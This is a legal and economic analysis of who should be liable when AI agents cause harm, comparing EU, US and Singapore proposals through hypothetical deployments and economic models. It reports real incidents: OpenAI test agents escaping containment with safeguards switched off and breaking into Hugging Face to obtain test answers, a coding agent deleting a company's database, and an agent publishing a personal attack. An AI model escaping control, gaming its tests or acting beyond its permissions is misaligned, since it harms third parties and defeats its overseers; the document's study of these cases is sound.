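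The definition of high risk requires harm that is random and goes beyond what one can reasonably expect. Recital 13 contrasts people on a public square, who are unknown when the system starts, with patients who have agreed to surgery. Z's customers resemble the people on the square, so the break-in fits the idea of random harm. But as reports of agents breaking into systems become more common, Y could argue that such behaviour is no longer unexpected. Parliament presumably did not intend more frequent accidents to weaken liability, and a legislator should remove the requirement that harm go beyond reasonable expectation.

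The list would also lag behind the technology, because system providers can add tools or replace the underlying model within a day. The Commission would review the list at least every six months, and changes would take effect six months after adoption, so an agent with a new ability could operate for about a year before strict liability applied to it. Recital 14 would allow changes to the critical sectors only once a year.

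The resolution suggests that operators should be strictly liable for an unlisted system that nobody has assessed yet if it repeatedly causes serious harm. A later listing should then apply retroactively from the first serious incident. This would help the victims of a second or third break-in, but they would have to show that the earlier incidents involved the same system. That is difficult when one model powers hundreds of products and changes between incidents. The draft's articles contain no such rule, so the Commission would have had to add it.

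### Bertolini's case for a single operator

Bertolini agrees with the Parliament that operators should be strictly liable but disagrees with making several of them jointly liable. In 2020 Bertolini advised the legal affairs committee to hold liable only the party best able to identify, control and manage the risk, including through insurance. Bertolini's July 2025 study develops that argument.

The definition of operator is broad. For an automated car, the manufacturer, the mechanic and the companies that run the communications network and smart road system might all be operators. Bertolini thinks joint liability, under which any of them could be made to pay, helps the victim only if the law has already established that each of them is liable for the accident.

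In the usual example, two hunters fire at the same moment with weapons of the same calibre, and one bullet hits a third hunter. Nobody can tell whose bullet it was, but a court can reasonably hold both liable because both did the same dangerous thing and either shot could have caused the injury. Bertolini argues that the uncertainty is often deeper with AI, as if nobody knew whether a bullet, a wolf or a falling branch had killed the hunter.

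Bertolini gives a more realistic example in which a driver with AI-controlled prosthetic arms goes off the road and dies. The driver may have made a mistake, or the system may have misread the nerve signals. The maintenance may have been poor, perhaps because the driver missed an appointment, or the car may have failed. These causes would make different people liable under different rules, and some of them exclude others.

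The Parliament's text defines an operator as someone who controls "a risk", and Bertolini infers that each operator answers only for the risk it controls. A firm that maintains a prosthesis would not be liable for an error in the original software. Victims who could not tell what had caused the harm would have to sue every operator or risk a court deciding that they had chosen the wrong one. That would restore the expensive search for causes that strict liability should remove.

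On another reading, people would be liable simply because they are operators. Bertolini accepts that joint liability would then work, but objects that every operator would buy insurance against every accident. Nuclear insurers raised the same objection in the 1950s, when they argued for channelling liability to the operator alone.

The draft's wording seems to favour the reading that Bertolini rejects. Article 4 makes the operator liable for "any harm or damage" the system causes, regardless of whose part of it failed. Under Article 12, each operator's degree of control affects only how they divide the cost. If courts read the text this way, Z and its customers could sue any operator once they had shown that the assistant broke in. Whether the cause lay in the model, the standing instructions or the choice of browser tool would matter only when the operators divided the cost. Bertolini's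 argument about duplicate insurance would remain, but the argument about having to sue everyone would be much weaker.

Having a single operator would not remove all causal uncertainty either. If the refund in deployment B goes to the wrong account, the agent may have chosen that account, the customer may have mistyped the number, or the bank may have made an error. Someone must still establish that the agent caused the loss before its operator has to pay.

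The Expert Group had proposed measures for this problem. Producers would have to build in logging where it was appropriate and proportionate. If the logs were missing, or if the victim could not get reasonable access to them, the court would presume what the victim needed the logs to prove. An operator who had to pay because logs were missing could recover the money from the producer who had failed to build in logging.

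The experts also proposed joint liability for firms that supply parts of one "commercial and technological unit", when the victim can show that one part caused the damage but not which one. A court would consider whether the firms market the parts together, how much the parts depend on each other, and whether they are made specifically for each other. HubSpot's agent builder, which runs only on OpenAI's models, would come close to such a unit. An assistant that can switch between several developers' models would fit the description less well.

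### One entry point for victims

Bertolini calls the alternative a "one-stop shop". The victim would sue the last firm to come into contact with them, provided that firm controlled the AI system and used it to provide a product or service. The firm would pay and could then recover the money from others along the supply chain. European sales law similarly makes the seller liable to the buyer for faulty goods, whoever caused the fault.

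The arrangement depends on who can afford a lawsuit. A customer who lost 200 euros is unlikely to commission an expert report on a language model. A company that had to refund thousands of customers for the same fault could investigate it once and bring one claim against its supplier. It could also negotiate a lower price or switch to a safer system. Bertolini expects these commercial pressures and product safety law to do more for safety than liability, whose main purpose should be compensation.

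Bertolini would allow few defences, such as force majeure and perhaps totally reckless behaviour by the victim that was the main cause of the accident. Bertolini would also set no European cap on compensation. Two million euros is far more than a faulty smart home device is likely to cost anyone, but far too little for a crash involving several people or a failure in high-frequency trading. That criticism also applies to the example above, in which the cap left Z and its customers with 400,000 euros of losses. But without a cap, Y might find it harder to buy the insurance the victims would depend on.

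In deployment B, this rule identifies the company whose website the shopper used, which the shopper already knows. In deployment A it identifies Y, but the fit is weaker because Z's customers never used Y's assistant and had no contact with any firm behind it. "The last party entering into contact with the victim" makes sense for a shop or hospital but needs a different meaning for strangers affected through a hacked server. A legislator would need to add that the firm running the agent counts as the party in contact with everyone the agent affects.

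### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

Bertolini suggests another definition that would avoid adding a new term to European law. The AI Act already defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity.

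Bertolini would prefer to make both strictly liable, each for its own activity. If someone suffered harm while using a product that a provider offered under its own name, the provider would pay. If another business was using the system professionally when it caused the harm, that business would pay as the deployer. Bertolini believes that simple facts would always settle which of them was liable, without any need to find out what went wrong inside the system. The study nevertheless mentions joint liability as a further protection for victims, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier criticism.

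| | A: Alice's hosted assistant | B: a company's customer-facing agent | C: a self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's frontend operator | Alice on a literal reading, perhaps also Y | The company | The user |
| Parliament's backend operator | Y, perhaps also the model developer | The software firm, perhaps also the model developer | Nobody, unless a firm keeps updating and supporting the agent |
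| Bertolini's single operator | Y | The company | Nobody, because the user offers no product or service |
| AI Act provider | Y for the assistant, the developer for the model | The software firm for the agent, the developer for the model | Perhaps only the developer, for the model |
| AI Act deployer | Nobody | The company | Nobody |

This is clearly better for Alice. As a private user she is not a deployer, so she would owe the strangers nothing under the strict liability rule, though she could still be liable under ordinary law if she had been careless. Y, whose name would be on the product, would be liable as the assistant's provider.

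However, the provider test can identify more than one firm. Y is the provider of a system, and the model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. Bertolini's rule is for high-risk systems, so it would presumably apply to Y and leave Y to seek recourse from the developer. A statute should state this expressly, because otherwise Z could sue both and they would dispute whose product had caused the harm.

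The test works least well for deployment C. The home user is not a deployer, and the person who assembles an agent for private use does not obviously offer it under a name or trademark. The developer who published the model's weights may be a provider even though the model is free, but a rule limited to AI systems would not cover a model on its own. The Parliament's definition, by contrast, makes the home user strictly liable and requires that user to buy insurance. Neither approach gives the victim a defendant who is easy to find and able to pay.

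### The critics and the withdrawn directive

Some critics think operator liability is the wrong approach. Gerhard Wagner, a German liability scholar whom Bertolini cites as a dissenter, would place liability mainly on manufacturers. As software takes over decisions, its manufacturer increasingly determines how safely it behaves and can correct a fault in every copy. The 2019 experts considered the same point when discussing self-driving cars.

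The point is stronger for AI agents than for cars, since Alice controlled neither the route to her goal nor the model that chose it. But manufacturers are liable under product liability law only if their product is defective, and it may be impossible to prove a defect when an agent has behaved badly once in a million tasks. Bertolini adds that claimants brought few cases under the old Product Liability Directive and won even fewer. The revised directive makes evidence easier to obtain but still requires a defect. With the backend operator, the Parliament tried to hold the firm behind the software liable without requiring a defect, but excluding producers largely defeats that purpose.

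In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives instead of the Parliament's regulation. One became the revised Product Liability Directive. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims sue under national fault-based laws. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's behaviour. Because the directive would not have made anyone strictly liable, it would have done little for Z's customers if everyone behind Alice's assistant had been careful.

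When Bertolini's study appeared, the Commission was considering withdrawing the AI Liability Directive, citing a lack of political consensus. Bertolini argued that withdrawal would leave national courts and legislatures to develop conflicting rules, but that passing the directive unchanged would be even worse, because a weak European law would make a better one harder to adopt. Bertolini recommended rewriting the directive as a strict liability rule for high-risk systems, or at least as a rule that presumed the operator's fault.

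The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal. A victim in the EU can claim under the revised Product Liability Directive if a defective product caused a loss that the directive covers. For other losses, national law determines who must pay. Germany's keeper rule applies to driverless cars but not to an assistant that breaks into a server.

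## Proposals that name the developer, the deployer or a group of firms

The European Parliament's draft would have required courts to decide who had a degree of control over an AI system, and almost everybody behind Alice's assistant might have qualified. Most American proposals since 2025 instead name a role, usually the developer. Victims would then know whom to sue, but under several of these proposals they would still have to prove something close to carelessness or a defect.

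### Weil's case against the developer

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for strict liability in a 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The people whom an advanced AI system may harm often have no contract with its developer, so the developer can ignore their losses unless a court makes it pay. Negligence law is poorly suited to making it pay, because claimants must name a precaution that the developer should have taken, and for some risks nobody knows one yet. The only safe choice may have been to delay the model or not to train it, and courts rarely judge such decisions. A strictly liable developer would have to weigh those decisions itself.

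Some disasters would cost more than any developer or insurer could pay. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages (a sum on top of the victim's loss) in smaller cases that could have ended much worse. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's network and causes one million dollars of damage, and the court finds a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the same failure would have caused a 100-billion-dollar disaster. If the developer and its insurers could have paid only ten billion of that, the punitive damages would be the uncollectable 90 billion divided by ten thousand, or nine million dollars. The proposal is hard to apply because no court has a reliable way to estimate the probability.

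Weil also proposes compulsory insurance. In the article, Weil relies mainly on the Restatement's test for abnormally dangerous activities, which American judges have been reluctant to extend to products. Statutes offer a more direct route, and Weil supported one in Rhode Island.

### Rhode Island's two bills

Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson introduced matching bills, S358 and H5224, in early 2025 to close a gap in liability for harm involving AI. In the Rhode Island Legislative Press Bureau's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), they say that users are already liable if they intend harm or should have expected it. But when the AI system misbehaves by itself, they say, victims probably have no claim against the user and will struggle to prove that the developer was negligent.

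The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), defines the developer as whoever trained a very large model, one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over 100 million dollars. A firm that fine-tunes such a model also becomes a developer if it uses at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spends over ten million dollars. The original developer remains responsible for copies that others leave unchanged, combine with other software or fine-tune for up to one million dollars. A firm that spends five million dollars on fine-tuning seems to fit neither category, because it is not a developer and its model may no longer count as a copy of the original.

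The developer is liable, however careful it was, if two conditions are met. First, the model must have injured a non-user through conduct that would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done it. Second, neither the user nor any firm that modified the model or built on it intended that conduct or could have anticipated it. Similarly, an employer pays for an employee's careless driving even if it trained the employee well, but not for an accident that no careful driver could have avoided.

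The bill also covers the model's state of mind, which matters for torts and crimes that require intention. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm that American hacking laws fit agents poorly. The main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, and nobody may have intended an agent's intrusion. Under the Rhode Island bill, the court would presume that the model had the state of mind of a person who acted in the same way. The developer could rebut that presumption, but not by arguing that software has no mind.

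Alice's case satisfies the first condition, because a person who broke into Z's servers to fetch a document would have committed a crime. The second is harder to satisfy, because Y's terms warned that the agent might do unexpected things, and the developer could argue that Y had therefore anticipated the break-in. More reports of such incidents would weaken the case for liability, as they would under the European Parliament's definition of high risk.

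Carson and three colleagues corrected this in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), which asks whether the user or an intermediary was negligent, rather than whether they could have anticipated the harm. If both were careful, the developer pays. But the bill makes their care a condition of the developer's liability instead of making their negligence a defence, so Z and its customers would apparently have to prove that both took proper care before they could claim against the developer. It would be better to make the developer liable unless it proved that somebody else's negligence caused the harm, and better still to let it argue that point in a recourse action after it has paid.

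The second bill is broader in two other ways. It has no computing threshold, so any firm that trains or fine-tunes an AI system is a developer, including Y if it has fine-tuned its model. It also no longer excludes users, so Alice could claim if the agent leaked her own card details.

In return, developers would get stronger defences. Under both versions, the developer owes nothing if the AI met the standard of care for a human doing the same job, or if it merely performed worse than the user expected without doing anything wrongful, as when an agent fails to book Alice's class. The 2026 text makes these defences "absolute", so they also defeat claims under the common law and other statutes. A developer could then defend against a claim about its own careless training by showing that its model behaved adequately. That clause might leave some victims worse off than they are today if it were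 copied into a general liability statute.

The comparison with a human also affects deployment B, where a company's website agent pays refunds. If the agent misreads a number and sends money to the wrong account, and a careful clerk could have made the same mistake, the developer pays nothing. It is easier to hold the developer liable when an agent breaks into a server, because a careful clerk would not do that.

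For deployment C, the agent that somebody runs at home, the 2025 bill gives victims a better defendant than most definitions in older laws do. The developer who published the weights stays liable for the copies, and a firm that spent over 100 million dollars on training can usually pay. But the developer is liable only if the home user did not foresee the agent's conduct, and a victim who cannot find the user would struggle to show that.

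The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed the second bill, arguing that a model's original developer has little or no insight into how others use it, and that many products combine several models, each from a different team. The bill partly answers the first objection, because the developer is not liable when a negligent user or intermediary caused the conduct. The second objection is harder to answer, because the bill has no rule for choosing between two developers when an agent plans with one firm's model and reads the screen with another's.

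Both bills stalled in committee. On 18 March 2025, a Senate committee recommended holding S358 for further study (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*, 2025), and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead from 20 June. A House committee made the same recommendation for the new bill on 26 March 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026).

### Developers in Congress

On 19 November 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), focuses on safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers against dangerous models. In December, the news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

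That trigger fits Alice's case well, because Z and its customers are third parties and nobody intended the break-in. It doesn't use Rhode Island's comparison with a sane adult, but it may cover more than its sponsors want, since a mistaken refund or a misdirected email is also an unintended action. Jacobs describes the proposal as a floor, so states could adopt stronger rules and a bill like Rhode Island's could operate alongside it. In early December the proposal was still a draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

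Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reported in October, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, that the bill would clarify developers' liability for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue them. This would not necessarily make developers strictly liable, because a statute can help victims by presuming fault or giving them access to the developer's files and still let a careful developer win.

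The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products for liability purposes and let victims sue developers under federal law for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. It would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. The bill has not become law. Under it, the strangers in Alice's case would still need to prove a defect.

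The Act also makes a deployer liable as a developer if it causes the harm by substantially modifying the AI system or by intentionally misusing it contrary to its intended use. The company in deployment B, which only fills in the software firm's template, has done neither. If it changed the agent to pay refunds from an account that the software firm had told customers to keep separate, it might have done both.

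European product law draws a similar line. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, points out that under the revised Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. The rule works well for machines, which seldom change after the sale, but agents change constantly as customers add tools, rewrite standing instructions and let the agent store memories. The makers of general-purpose agents invite these changes. Courts would probably treat most of them as ordinary use, which would leave the developer liable for combinations it never tested.

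### Everyone who used the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm. They may not defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The section does not create strict liability, so it does not need to define the operator. If Z sued Alice in California, Z would still have to prove negligence. Alice could not argue in her defense that the agent had acted alone, but she could still show that she had been careful, that her request had not caused the break-in, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that Y or the developer was more to blame.

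Under California's AB 316, a firm like Y can no longer use its most convenient excuse, that nobody is responsible when an agent ignores its instructions and acts by itself. The firm can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and a competent lawyer can recast the first defence as the second. IMDA's working group thought the unpredictability of agents was one of the main obstacles for victims, so the surviving defence may matter more than the one California abolished.

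### Whoever gave the instruction

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, discussed responsibility for agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan quotes him comparing agents to tools, on the grounds that nobody asks what to do about a tool that has done what somebody told it to do. Ferguson thought that describing agents as if they were people helps companies avoid liability for what they caused, and he saw no need for new laws yet.

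According to Hennis, Ferguson said that when companies had described systems as acting beyond human control, audit trails later showed that the systems had followed someone's instructions. Reuters read the remarks as aimed at developers. Hennis thinks the reasoning also applies to whoever gave the instructions, which may be a team at the business using the agent.

Defining the operator as "whoever gave the instruction" would work when the instruction itself was harmful, for example if a company told its agent to refuse every refund. Alice told her agent to book a class and to ask before doing anything sensitive. It did something that nobody had told it to do, so it was not acting like an obedient tool. Treating her general request as an instruction to succeed by any means would make her liable for the one thing she had tried to prevent. Y also instructed the agent, through its standing instructions,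 and so did whoever trained the model to persist when it meets an obstacle. The test needs a rule for choosing between these sources of instruction.

Ferguson's speech did not create a rule, and Z's customers could not sue under the FTC's statute because the FTC enforces it itself. The speech may still help victims indirectly. Zweifel-Keegan expects that, to withstand an FTC investigation, companies will need permanent logs showing who authorised a task, which permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Those logs would also be useful evidence in a claim for compensation.

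### IMDA's group of firms

IMDA's working group discussed two forms of strict liability in May 2026. In the first, a defined group, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, would share liability, and the victim could claim against any of them. The firms would then divide the cost in separate proceedings, based partly on each firm's degree of control. Those proceedings would involve complex technical evidence and could take a long time, so the second form would make one firm pay first and recover from the others. The law would choose that firm for its ability to pay or its proximity.

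Those two criteria can select different firms. In deployment A, the model developer is probably the richest and Y is the nearest. Paying first is also a burden, even for a firm that eventually gets its money back. A start-up that had to compensate forty victims and then wait about two years for the developer's contribution might not survive.

Members who favoured strict liability expected it to spare victims a dispute over fault, make users more confident, and encourage firms to limit their products to tasks they could make safe. Opponents feared unlimited liability. They argued that older strict liability rules cover dangerous activities or defective products, whose scope is clear or limited, whereas harm from agents can spread widely and unpredictably, so firms might stay out of some markets. But if the loss is left with victims, such as the people in Z's leak, wider harm means that more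 people have to bear it themselves. The risk of widespread harm is therefore a better argument for a cap and compulsory insurance than for rejecting strict liability.

Opponents also worried about moral hazard, meaning that users would take less care if somebody else paid. Another objection was that careful firms would gain nothing from their care. Others replied that a responsible firm should still be liable, because it released its agent knowing that agents are unpredictable. That reply does not address moral hazard among users.

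The group also discussed presumptions that would shift the burden of proof without imposing strict liability. It expected unequal bargaining power to persist under any regime, because larger firms can pass the cost back to smaller ones through their terms of use. The paper leaves insurance to later work and notes that control may shift towards the model developer when agents are built on the most advanced models, which would affect which firm is chosen to pay first.

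| | A: Alice's hosted assistant | B: a company's customer-facing agent | C: a self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island, 2025 | The model developer, if the model was large enough | The same, unless a careful clerk could have made the mistake | The developer who published the weights, if the model was large enough |
| Rhode Island, 2026 | The model developer, and Y if it fine-tuned the model | The model developer, and the software firm if it fine-tuned the model | The developer who published the weights, or a user who fine-tuned them |
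| AI LEAD Act, if there is a defect | Probably Y, the model developer or both | The software firm or model developer, and the company if it modified or misused the agent | Probably the developer who published the weights |
| Whoever gave the instruction | Alice, or Y through its standing instructions | The company | The user |
| IMDA's firm that pays first | Y for proximity, the model developer for money | The company or software firm for proximity, the model developer for money | No firm, unless the group includes the developer who published the weights |

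### When contracts make the choice matter little

Most of the firms in this table have contracts with one another, so the one that the law names need not be the one that finally bears the cost. Earlier examples put the chance that Alice's assistant causes an intrusion at one in a thousand per year and the damage at 1.4 million euros. The expected damage is therefore 1,400 euros per subscriber per year. (The figures are invented and far too high for a product that anyone would buy, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow.)

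If the law makes Y pay, Y adds 1,400 euros to the annual price. If it makes the model developer pay, the developer charges Y 1,400 euros more per subscriber, and Y passes that on. If Alice had to pay and could insure herself at cost, she would spend 1,400 euros on a policy and expect her subscription to be that much cheaper. Her total cost is the same under all three rules. The incentive to take care is also the same, because whoever bears the risk can pay the others to reduce it. If the developer could halve the risk for 300 euros per subscriber, whoever bore the risk would pay for the improvement.

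The strangers' lack of a contract does not by itself change this. It means that someone in the chain has to be liable, because otherwise the assistant's price leaves out the damage and people use it more than they would if they paid its full cost. But once someone is liable, which firm it is makes little difference except to legal costs, provided the firms are well informed, can pay and can bargain cheaply.

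A software firm and a large retailer in deployment B come fairly close to those conditions. They can agree on who pays for mistaken refunds, and if the law holds the wrong firm liable, an indemnity clause can shift the cost to the other. Some suppliers offer such clauses unasked. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) cites Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers against copyright suits over material its AI generated. The analysis suggests that such a promise can attract users and also commit the supplier to avoiding infringements.

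### When the named person cannot pay

Alice, by contrast, might own 50,000 euros. If she alone were liable for the 1.4 million, she could lose no more than she owns, so a one-in-a-thousand annual risk would give her an expected loss of 50 euros a year instead of 1,400. She would have no reason to pay 1,400 euros for insurance against it.

Suppose Y could employ people to answer approval requests while customers sleep. This would cost 200 euros per subscriber per year and halve the number of intrusions, preventing 700 euros of expected damage, so it is worth doing. Alice would not pay extra for it, because it would reduce her expected loss by only 25 euros. If Y were liable and could pay, Y would introduce it. Economists call Alice's weak incentive the judgment-proof problem, and it gives legislators a strong reason not to make private users solely liable.

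Small firms can also be unable to pay for the harm they cause. If Y had only five million euros and no insurance, the fourth of the hundred intrusions it should expect each year would bankrupt it. Like Alice, Y would then have too little reason to prevent the rest, so a rule that makes the system provider liable works only if insurance is compulsory or a second defendant is liable when the provider can't pay. Weil's punitive damages address the same problem for the largest developers, whose worst accidents would cause more harm than even they could pay for.

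According to De Chiara and colleagues, the economists Hay and Spier showed in 2005 that making users solely liable for harm to strangers leads to the best outcome if users can pay in full and can see how much manufacturers invest in safety. When users cannot pay in full, it may be desirable to make the manufacturer liable for the shortfall.

In the example, Alice would owe the first 50,000 euros and Y the remaining 1.35 million. Y's expected cost would be 1,350 euros per subscriber, so it would still spend 200 euros to halve the risk. Alice would still have a reason to be careful, which addresses IMDA's worry about moral hazard, and the victims would still be paid. But owing 50,000 euros because of a class booking would bankrupt Alice. A fixed contribution of a few hundred euros, like the excess on a motor policy, might keep users careful enough and cost them much less.

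### The University of Barcelona model

Prices also fail to correct a poor choice of defendant when one party cannot see how careful another has been. De Chiara and colleagues, all economists, built a mathematical model of this problem that compares liability for the AI's developer with liability for its "operator". They use "operator" to mean the person who uses the AI to make a decision, such as an engineer or doctor, so "user" is clearer here.

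The user can do nothing, which earns nothing and harms nobody, or carry out a risky project. The project brings a gain *V*, but with probability *q* conditions are bad and it does a greater harm *H* to strangers. An AI system recommends for or against the project. With probability *p* the system is reliable and its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it is hallucinating and is right half the time, so overall it is right with probability (1 + *p*)/2. The developer can spend money to raise *p*, but the user cannot see whether it has done so. The user can pay *k* to check the recommendation, which exposes a hallucination with probability *m*. If the project does harm, the user may also suffer a reputational loss *d*. Nobody in the model is risk-averse.

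Suppose a project gains 100 euros but does 1,000 euros of harm in bad conditions, which occur 20 percent of the time. The AI is reliable 80 percent of the time, a check exposes 75 percent of hallucinations, and reputation plays no role. In 1,000 uses, the AI recommends going ahead 740 times. A hundred of those recommendations are hallucinations, and 20 of the hallucinations lead to harm.

Checking every go-ahead reveals 75 hallucinations. The user drops those projects, because without a usable recommendation the expected harm of 200 euros per project exceeds the gain of 100. This prevents 15 accidents, worth 15,000 euros, but gives up gains of 7,500. Over 740 checks, the net benefit is about ten euros each. A user who is liable for the harm will therefore check whenever a check costs less than ten euros, which is also best for society. If the developer is liable, the user will never check,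 because finding a hallucination would only make them lose a project worth 100 euros.

Developer liability, by contrast, encourages the developer to make the agent more reliable. Raising reliability from 80 to 90 percent would cut accidents from 20 to 10 and save a liable developer 10,000 euros. If the user were liable, the developer would save nothing and could not charge more for an improvement that customers cannot see. The better rule depends on whether the user's check or the developer's improvement is worth more. If a check costs 5 euros, user liability adds 3,800 euros of value per 1,000 uses. If the improvement costs 6,000 euros, developer liability adds 7,000 euros, because 10 fewer accidents and 30 more projects are together worth 13,000 euros.

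In the general version, De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability is preferable only where user checks are critical. As the basic technology improves, checks catch fewer errors, and at 90 percent reliability a check in the example is worth under five euros. Once society can do without checks, developer liability becomes the better rule because it makes the AI even more reliable. The best party to hold liable can therefore change over time, which is a reason for a statute to provide for its own review.

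They also find that developer liability can make people use AI too little, because users who care about their reputation expect to have little reason to check its work and prefer to avoid the risk. If users become better at spotting errors, the developer may invest less, and the AI may end up less accurate. Another option they consider is to make the developer liable only if the user supervised the AI properly. This further narrows the case for user liability, mostly to users with little reputation to lose, but courts would need evidence of how well the user had supervised the AI.

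The model assumes that a person decides after seeing the AI's recommendation, and this is the main assumption that fails for agents. Alice's agent acted at midnight without showing her anything, so she had nothing to check, and people buy such assistants to avoid checking. Without that step, the model's only argument for making the user liable fails. That argument is more persuasive for deployment B if a company employee approves large refunds.

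The model has no counterpart to Y, which stands between the developer and Alice. Y resembles the user who checks, because it can test the developer's AI model before release and hold back dangerous actions. Making only the developer liable would weaken Y's reason to take these precautions, while making only Y liable would weaken the developer's reason to improve the AI model. Independent tests of how often each AI model breaks its instructions would ease the second problem, since Y could then identify safer models and pay more for them.

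Deployment C has no such solution. The home user downloads the model for free, so the developer cannot pass on the cost of liability through the price, and the user cannot reward greater safety by paying more. A liable developer would have to cover the damage from its other income, start charging for the model or stop publishing the weights.

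## Three incidents: an operator who was clear, disputed or hidden

The break-in at cloud host Z is invented, so its facts are complete and undisputed. Real victims have to start from what the companies admit and what the logs contain. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In April, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In February, an agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts.

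| | Hugging Face | PocketOS | matplotlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Several firms |
| System provider | OpenAI | Cursor, which makes a programming tool | In effect the owner, using the OpenClaw software |
| Deployer | OpenAI | PocketOS | None |
| End user | OpenAI's staff | PocketOS's staff | An anonymous person |
| Whose systems the agent acted on | Hugging Face's | Those of Railway, a cloud host | Those of GitHub, a code-sharing site |
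| Who suffered harm | Hugging Face | PocketOS and its customers | Scott Shambaugh |

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. In a public account on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had therefore left off the filters that normally stop such activity. It had tried to isolate the test from the internet, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's answers. They also used accounts on four other services. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

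Hugging Face had contained the intrusion by then. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of changes to its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines and reported the incident to the police.

OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents on its own systems and set the task for its own research. Another company's software formed part of the barrier around the test, but that company had no say in what the agents did. This should be the easiest case for any definition of the operator, and for most it is. OpenAI meets the German keeper test because it used the agents on its own account and decided why and where they ran. It is the operator under the Rome Convention because its staff were making use of the agents in the course of their work and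 nobody else controlled the navigation. It also made the decisions that matter under *Bestfoods*, about containment and which safeguards to leave off. Even the French division of custody causes no difficulty, because OpenAI had custody of both structure and behaviour.

### Is a laboratory test "operation"?

Some definitions would nevertheless not cover OpenAI, because they assume an operator offers something to the public. A company has no reason to declare itself the provider of a prototype it doesn't intend to sell, and a licensing scheme limited to public services would not cover the prototype. Bertolini's single operator is a firm that uses an AI system to provide a product or service, which OpenAI was not doing. The EU's AI Act does not apply to testing before release unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI had planned a test outside those conditions, so Hugging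 Face would have to argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached its servers.

Under California's definition for driverless cars, the operator is the person who engages the technology, which here could mean the employee who started the test. A statute on agents should follow the Rome Convention and attribute the employee's use to the employer.

The older laws suggest when a test becomes operation. A plane on a test flight is still in flight, and German courts ask whether the harm came from the danger for which the legislature imposed liability. For an agent, much of that danger lies in its ability to act on other people's systems. A test should therefore count as operation once the agent reaches one of those systems, if not earlier, even if the firm meant to contain it. Otherwise the law would exempt some of the riskiest uses, in which a developer runs its strongest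 models after deliberately turning off their safeguards.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Anthropic found similar cases when it reviewed its own tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that several Anthropic models had entered the systems of three organisations because a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet.

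Rhode Island's 2025 bill makes the developer strictly liable only if the user could not have anticipated the model's conduct, but here OpenAI is both developer and user. If California is right that the attack was foreseeable, Hugging Face would lose its strict liability claim and have to prove negligence, because OpenAI should have anticipated the attack. The 2026 bill has the same flaw, since strict liability under it depends on whether the user was careless. Both conditions should apply only when the user is not the developer.

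### Lawsuits against a known operator

OpenAI's admission settled who had run the agents, but the lawsuits that followed would not compensate Hugging Face. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST seeks no damages and that Hugging Face is not a party. LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

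LASST relies on California's anti-hacking law and on AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm by itself. Together they may not be enough, because the anti-hacking law applies to people who act knowingly and AB 316 does not establish that knowledge. Forlini (2026) notes in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that OpenAI's staff repeatedly described the agents' behaviour as something the company "did not intend".

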